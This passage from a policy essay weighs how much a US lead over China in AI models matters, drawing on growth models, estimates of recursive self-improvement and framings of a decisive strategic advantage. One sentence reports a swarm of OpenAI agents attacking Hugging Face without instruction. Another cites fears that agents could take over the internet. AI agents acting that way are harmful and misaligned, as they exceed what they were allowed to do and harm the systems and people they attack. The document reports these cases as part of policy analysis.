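The "more than 45 percent" at the top of the range comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, where it is a yearly growth rate rather than a total gain, in a world where machines can do every human task. A total gain of 45% over ten years adds about 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, and a follower six months late would be about 2% behind. At 45% a year, an economy would become about 41 times as large in ten years, and the follower would be 17% behind. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*,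 a later version of the paper that gave the range, replaces Hanson's figure in the table with a note but keeps the range in its text.

The council accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but it excludes AGI from its analysis. It therefore doesn't examine the one case in its table where a lead of months could produce a large gap.

The council's evidence on today's AI doesn't show the United States pulling away from China. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government's spending was estimated at another $56 billion in 2025. But the council calls the performance gap between countries' best models "relatively small". It cites a Microsoft comparison of the seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, in which the last, Israel, was 11 months behind the United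 States. None of the GDP estimates compares the United States with China.

The evidence better fits a divergence between countries that use AI and countries that hardly use it. Middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people in low-income economies lack electricity.

### A model of rich and poor countries

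One of the council's sources explains how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if both had equally good models. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, model two countries that differ only in TFP. They treat AI as a kind of capital, which they call robots, that can do much of the work people do. The gap then widens in four steps:

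1. Higher productivity gives the rich country higher wages.
2. Robots save more money where wages are high, so the rich country already uses more of them.
3. When robots improve, the country that uses more of them gains more.
4. Investors move capital from the poor country to the rich one, where it now earns more, and the poor country's GDP falls for a time.

If robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country's GDP may fall permanently because its exports lose value relative to its imports. The Council of Economic Advisers reports a long-run gain for the United States of 4.7–19.5% from the 2022 version of this model, with the highest figure when robots replace unskilled workers.

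The model fits the United States and China poorly. Chinese wages are lower, but China has slightly more factory robots per working-age person than the United States, the reverse of what the model would predict. "Robots" in the model can also include software, where the United States is stronger. China limits how much money can leave the country, which would weaken the fourth step. The opinion article *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen Gap Between Rich & Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) mentions the United States and China together, as countries that both had good sources of growth early in their development.

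### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the more extreme possibility that the leading country could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone, setting aside whether others would stop it by force. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the article speculative.

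The argument starts from AGI that can do physical as well as intellectual work. Countries could then use their output to create more labour, and growth would accelerate. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. For each country it uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start. This is the accelerating path from the lag calculation, with T = 1/(kY₀), so a larger economy reaches its date T sooner. Being smaller therefore has the same effect as being late. If the United States began at 3% growth and China's economy were 65% as large, T would be 33 years away for the United States and 51 for China. The difference in size would be worth 18 years, far more than a six-month lag in models.

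However, China's economy is larger after adjusting for its lower prices, and by that measure the same equation implies that China would outgrow the United States. Which measure is better depends on what a country would need to buy. The adjustment makes sense for factories and power stations that China can build itself, but it would overstate how many imported chips China can afford, since those are bought at market exchange rates.

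The argument's first difficulty is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

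No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have trouble producing advanced chips without the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that if trade stopped and every country's output fell by two-thirds, a country with most of the world's output would still have most of it. That assumes equal losses, but China makes more of its own industrial goods than the United States does, so it might lose less in many industries, though not in advanced chips.

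Allies might also hesitate to join such a bloc. If 51 of 100 people can band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could prevent such a split within its own country.

### Copying by followers

Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously than the other objections it considers. Followers can copy methods that a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* notes that catch-up growth has become stronger since the late 1980s and that poorer countries as a whole have been closing the gap since 2000. Chinese AI developers already learn from American models, including by distillation.

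Copying might become even easier after AGI, because American companies would want to sell to foreign customers. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The American companies earn money, but the robots and factory are in Germany. To prevent such transfers, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, making the country poorer in the short run for the sake of a larger share of world output later. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It sees American controls on chip exports as a start.

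Two developments could make copying harder. If AI systems did nearly all the research, few people would know a company's secrets, so rivals would have fewer people to hire away or bribe. New methods might also need more chips than the follower has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that recent improvements in training methods help large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better method is useless to a developer without enough computing power, so China could fall behind even if it knew everything American laboratories know.

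A follower also needs people with the skills to adapt a technology to local conditions. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend investing in these skills, especially for countries below a certain threshold of human capital. China has many science and engineering graduates, so a lack of these skills is unlikely to hold it back.

### China's advantage in physical production

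Even with superhuman AI, a country would need factories, mines, power stations and robots to multiply its output. China is better placed than the United States to build most of these, given its lead in making robots and adding generating capacity. Forethought thinks China might produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out.

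The value of a larger industrial base depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. If the number of machines doubles every d years, a base that is R times as large is worth a head start of d × log₂R years. China generates about 2.2 times as much electricity as the United States. The table uses that ratio as a rough stand-in for R and compares the resulting head start with a six-month American lead.

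| Time for machines to double | Advantage from a six-month lead | Head start equal to a base 2.2 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 times | 11.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 14 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3.5 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 5 weeks |

China's larger industrial base outweighs the American lead unless the stock of machines doubles faster than about every five months. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that pace, even $1 trillion of factories and robots would take almost nine years to exceed the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world today. But Forethought has since said that faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might have improved itself far beyond AGI before the build-out began.

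The comparison is very different for chips than for electricity. The United States has seven times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of almost three doublings. China would benefit from its industrial base mainly if good AI were already available and the world were short of machines for it to operate. If chips remained scarce, the United States would have the advantage in both models and the chips to run them.

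Local opposition could also slow the American build-out. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies already use AI in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of development to its own models and works faster as a result. But no model can yet design and build its successor alone, and Anthropic writes that this outcome is not inevitable.

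Cunningham and colleagues gather further evidence from the companies:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that its models made them about four times as productive.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by its models and its staff, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.
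- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures show that use is growing rapidly, but they are weak evidence of faster progress. Engineers can merge more code without making better discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The companies also have an interest in showing that their products work.

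Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep speeding up even with no more researchers or chips. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The condition is

a × b × c > 1

where a is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort, b is the extra research effort from better AI, and c is the extra AI ability from better algorithms. The economists set a at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on Epoch's index, the ECI, where c is about 6.5. So b must be more than 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

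The estimated gain in researchers' productivity is about 9% for each point of ability, based on a fourfold rise over the 16 points by which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 outscores its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, each extra point of ability leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, so the effect dies out. To meet the condition, the models would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

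The fourfold figure is probably too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2–4% a point. But an average over all 16 points could understate the recent effect. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. In METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

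A shortage of chips could prevent AI from accelerating AI research. Laboratories test most research ideas by running experiments on chips, and by one estimate, experiments accounted for 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If AI could produce many more ideas, companies might not have enough chips to test them. That would slow acceleration everywhere but probably hurt Chinese developers more, because they have fewer chips.

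In another feedback loop, better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can speed up progress at a company even if AI hardly affects GDP. It already favours American companies, which earn far more from AI than Chinese ones and so have much more to reinvest.

But faster AI research might not produce faster economic growth. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, mathematics and software, where a computer can check the results, but remain much less useful in work that is harder to check. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The gap between American and Chinese models could therefore widen for years with almost no change in the two countries'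 relative GDP.

### What would show that compounding had begun

Rapid progress alone wouldn't show that AI improvements are compounding, because companies keep adding researchers and chips. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a version of the reproduction number from epidemiology. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, just as an epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. AI could improve quickly without reaching that point, or pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration.

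The clearest sign that AI is speeding up its own development would be American models improving faster and faster over several generations while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. If the yearly rise in the best ECI score went from its recent 14 points to 20 and then 30 without a matching increase in chips or researchers, AI would probably be driving the acceleration. A single jump could be temporary, since AI may quickly improve the easy parts of model training and then get stuck on the hard ones.

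Laboratories could detect the change earlier by giving similar research teams the same computing power but models of different ability, then measuring whether each extra ECI point raised research output by more than 15%. For the economy, the equivalent sign would be American TFP growth that rose from year to year, but TFP has hardly changed so far.

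## What each framing implies for strategy

Whether a lead of four to nine months is worth a great deal of money and diplomatic effort to defend depends on what the United States could do with it. Almost any amount would be reasonable if the lead could give the United States lasting power over China. If the lead mainly means having better software for half a year, the money and effort could do more elsewhere.

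### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as enough for "complete world domination". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang on two ways AI might provide one. A superintelligent system might cripple a rival's military command through cyberattacks, or improve itself until nobody could catch up with its owner's science.

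In either case, three conditions have to hold:

- The leader is well ahead when models become powerful enough to matter militarily.
- It quickly turns those models into weapons, cyber operations or industrial output.
- The rival can't copy or steal the capability in the meantime.

A simple calculation shows how the size of the lead and the speed of conversion work together. Suppose American models reach some useful ability L months before Chinese ones, and the two countries' armed forces then need C(US) and C(China) months to put it to use. The United States is alone in having the capability for

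L + C(China) − C(US) months

| Lead in models | American time to put it to use | Chinese time | Period of sole American use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | None; China is first by 3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Shortening American conversion time by nine months is worth as much as adding nine months to the lead in models. Cyber operations are probably the main exception, since they need little conversion. Graylin says that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. He gives no figure for China, so we can't tell which row of the table is most accurate.

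*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026; also published by RAND) argues that the central problem is converting AI-driven discoveries into geopolitical power. Private firms and universities will make most of these discoveries, and rivals will soon have them too, so the government has only a short time to assess each one and build something useful from it. To do this, it needs what the paper calls a "conversion machine". For example, two cybersecurity firms used AI to find flaws in PHP, the software behind an estimated 70% of websites. A government that learns of such flaws early can protect its own systems first. Repeating this often enough could produce a lasting advantage, though nothing close to world domination.

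China's nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to domination. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods. Even a few surviving missiles would make an attack on China extremely dangerous. Graylin adds that the leading country would have to use an untested system in an all-out first strike, or its advantage might disappear within weeks or months.

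The history of nuclear weapons doesn't settle how much a lead in AI would matter. The United States had a four-year nuclear monopoly, about eight times as long as a six-month lead in AI, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. But the Lowy Institute points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. Coming second mattered less in the Cold War. On this view, AI is a race only if it will be a more important weapon than the bomb and the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

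The sceptics' evidence is strongest on the copying condition. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite export controls, and Wang expects them to follow closely even if an American laboratory reaches superintelligence. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief in a durable lead the first of three assumptions behind the case for cutting safety rules. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, though a percentage gap is a poor guide to how many months separate them.

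Past copying is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most AI research. If progress compounded, a follower with few chips might fall far behind despite copying. A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but the present lead doesn't provide one. To gain one, the United States would need to convert its lead much faster and have much better security.

Pursuing such an advantage is risky even if it is out of reach. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain decisive power. The *Triple Risk* paper argues that leaders are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power. But it warns that this could change if one country's AI progress visibly accelerated, and that Taiwan is the most likely place for a crisis.

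### How the race story took hold in Washington

American concern about China as a rival began partly inside the government. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, one speaker traces it to the strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, in Trump's first term, and sees Biden's policy as a continuation. Transformer concentrates on what the technology industry added:

- 2017: Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
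- 2018: Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- 2021: A national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
- 2022: The Biden administration restricted chip exports a month before ChatGPT appeared, partly because some officials already thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.
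- 2024: In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
- 2024: A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for claimed that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

People have used the idea of a race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is closer to the deployment framing than to a race for AGI. A government that wants to beat China therefore has to decide which link between chips and national power matters most before it can choose a policy.

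Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that it misrepresents what China is doing and could bring about the race it describes. The main evidence is that Beijing has published no plan to reach AGI first and, as Transformer reports, has made no concerted move to centralise computing power for that purpose. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 gave some evidence of harm, complaining that Washington's talk of "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

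Transformer isn't a detached observer, since its reporter wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same subject. But the article doesn't simply serve its funder's side, because Transformer's main funder also supported two of the research institutes that the article says shaped the export controls.

The rivalry is real, and both governments treat AI as strategic. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that both countries see AI as one of the most important areas of their competition, if not the most important. Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make every part of the technology in China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold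 back others.

Some Chinese engineers feel they are in a race too, though mainly with other companies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his speciality within a year. He keeps working on it, saying he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because others would build the same thing anyway.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore weakens the mostly American idea that the race has a finish line, but not the claim that the two countries are rivals. The people who spread the story have commercial motives, which is a reason to check their claims, but those claims could still be true.

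### Amodei's limit on slowing down

A deliberate slowdown is a good test of these framings because it forces people to say how much of the lead they would give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for one because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to. He wants companies to start by giving outside evaluators permanent access. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and after that democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

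In a passage that Qian quotes, he also writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries. He thinks that if democracies slow down by more than that lead, projects associated with China's Communist Party will pull ahead.

If Chinese developers keep up their present pace, a six-month lead would let American companies stop improving their models for six months, or work at half speed for a year, without falling behind. Either choice would delay later advances by six months. But Amodei says greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two. Even one year is longer than almost all current estimates of the lead, so the delay he wants would exceed his own limit.

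Amodei hopes to gain the rest by widening the lead through stricter controls on chips and distillation, and by reaching an agreement with China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes a passage in which he expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years but fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. The controls would therefore come too late to help with that danger. Chinese commentators also see a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Rivals sometimes negotiate limits, but China's foreign ministry has dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering".

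But his limit may be too strict, because Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They learn from American models, use methods others have already proved, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The article puts them six to seven months behind now and estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

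The second figure is based on computing power. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation. If so, and if American models stopped improving, Chinese developers could quickly copy most of what those models can do, but might need up to 13 or 14 months to overtake them. The evidence on distillation is thin, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an American slowdown could last longer than the visible lead implies before Chinese developers moved ahead.

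Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the lead in models is the right measure. He considers the real American advantage to be computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one, and proposes slowing research while companies continue to deploy AI at full speed. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same relationship, if the American laboratory gave up half its research computing, its research would slow by about 30% and still be a third faster than its rival's.

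That calculation leaves out copying. If American laboratories worked almost twice as fast and nothing leaked, their lead would be growing steadily, but the measured lag has shown no clear trend. Parrack accepts that the lead means little if China can steal models or methods, and he wants companies to use a slowdown to improve their security. He also considers that the advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips in one project or if export controls failed.

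Moving fast can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such failures might lose little time. Altman and Elon Musk have supported pacing, but Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

### Whether any lead would be large enough

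Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Americans more willing to slow down. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that the country should first get further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which can't serve as a threshold for slowing down because it is never reached.

She thinks the reason is psychological. Whenever tests show China behind on models, people point to its engineers, electricity, data or use of AI, and count these as threats to the American lead. She therefore takes them one at a time:

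- Talent: at the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. A slowdown wouldn't last long enough for talent to change the order.
- Electricity: China's surplus is of little use without chips.
- Data: Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin training on much the same internet. Later training increasingly needs specialised data, an industry in which China is far behind.

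These replies are convincing for a slowdown of a year or so, though talent and electricity could matter more over a decade.

The adoption framing is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks that a country's power comes mainly from using AI has good reason to worry about its use in Chinese factories, whatever the gap between the two countries' models. This is a good argument against a slowdown that also restricts the use of AI, but a poor one against slowing only research, because companies could go on spreading the models they already have.

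The record of the past few years supports Qian. The lead peaked at 14 months in 2024. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and Aschenbrenner wrote that every month of lead would matter. By 2026 the lead was about half as long, and Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that "every month counts". But people in 2024 couldn't measure the lead this well, and they had less reason to slow down because models were less dangerous.

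In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with China close behind. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the company treats the second as "authoritarian AI leadership", although the two countries would be nearly even. If near-parity counts as defeat, giving up any part of the American lead will seem dangerous.

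But "never" is too strong. Amodei called for pacing when the lead was well under a year, so at least one firm believer in the race thinks the present lead is enough to begin pacing. Qian's description fits the White House better than it fits him. To prove her wrong, a government could announce in advance how long a lead, and on which tests, it would need to accept a slowdown of a given length.

### Four policies under the three framings

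Export controls divide the framings most sharply because their main benefit is a longer lead at the frontier. They also risk retaliation. China can restrict rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan points out in NDTV's report that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Graylin would keep controls only for military uses and weapons of mass destruction, though he accepts that broader ones might gain time in a war.

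Every framing offers some support for building data centres and adopting AI widely, but for different reasons. The same data centre, for example, can train a frontier model or serve ordinary businesses. Open-weight models are more divisive. They help American technology spread abroad, where Huawei is already bidding to build data centres for Egypt's government, but they also give Chinese developers an American model to learn from.

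Graylin uses two standard games to explain the disagreement over a negotiated slowdown. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, so both compete and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so cooperating makes sense for a hunter who trusts the other. He thinks the commercial side of AI is closer to a stag hunt. Believers in decisive advantage would reply that one country may be able to win the main benefits of AI alone and then turn on the other.

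The table gives the position that follows most naturally from each framing. A framing's supporters may disagree with some entries. For example, Amodei supports both strict export controls and a slowdown.

| Policy | Framing | Position and reason | Cost if the framing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Frontier race | Tighten them, because chips are China's main constraint | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation and a stronger Chinese chip industry, for a lead of little value |
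| Export controls | Deployment | Relax some of them, because factories can use small models and sales spread American technology | China gets the chips to catch up just when the frontier matters most |
| Export controls | No race | Limit them to military and weapons risks, because broad denial blocks cooperation | The United States gives up its strongest means of slowing a rival that is racing |
| Data-centre building | Frontier race | Build as fast as possible, to train stronger models and run more AI researchers | Huge spending on chips that soon lose value, and higher electricity prices |
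| Data-centre building | Deployment | Build to serve users, because businesses need cheap and reliable access | Too little computing power for frontier research |
| Data-centre building | No race | Let commercial demand decide, because there is no deadline to meet | A rival that built faster has more computing power when it becomes decisive |
| Adoption and open-weight models | Frontier race | Speed up military and government use, but keep the best models closed so that rivals can't copy them | Slow productivity growth at home, while developers abroad settle on Chinese models |
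| Adoption and open-weight models | Deployment | Make both the main priority, because the gains come from use | Rivals and criminals get strong models that nobody can recall |
| Adoption and open-weight models | No race | Support both, because several countries can gain at once | American openness helps a rival reach a decisive capability |
| Negotiated slowdown | Frontier race | Accept one only with strict verification, because a cheat could gain lasting dominance | Both countries take serious safety risks to win a race with no finish line |
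| Negotiated slowdown | Deployment | Accept one that covers frontier research but not the use of existing models, because it costs little growth | The United States gives up part of a lead that would have been decisive |
| Negotiated slowdown | No race | Seek one now, because both countries face the same dangers | China continues in secret and gains an advantage that can't be reversed |
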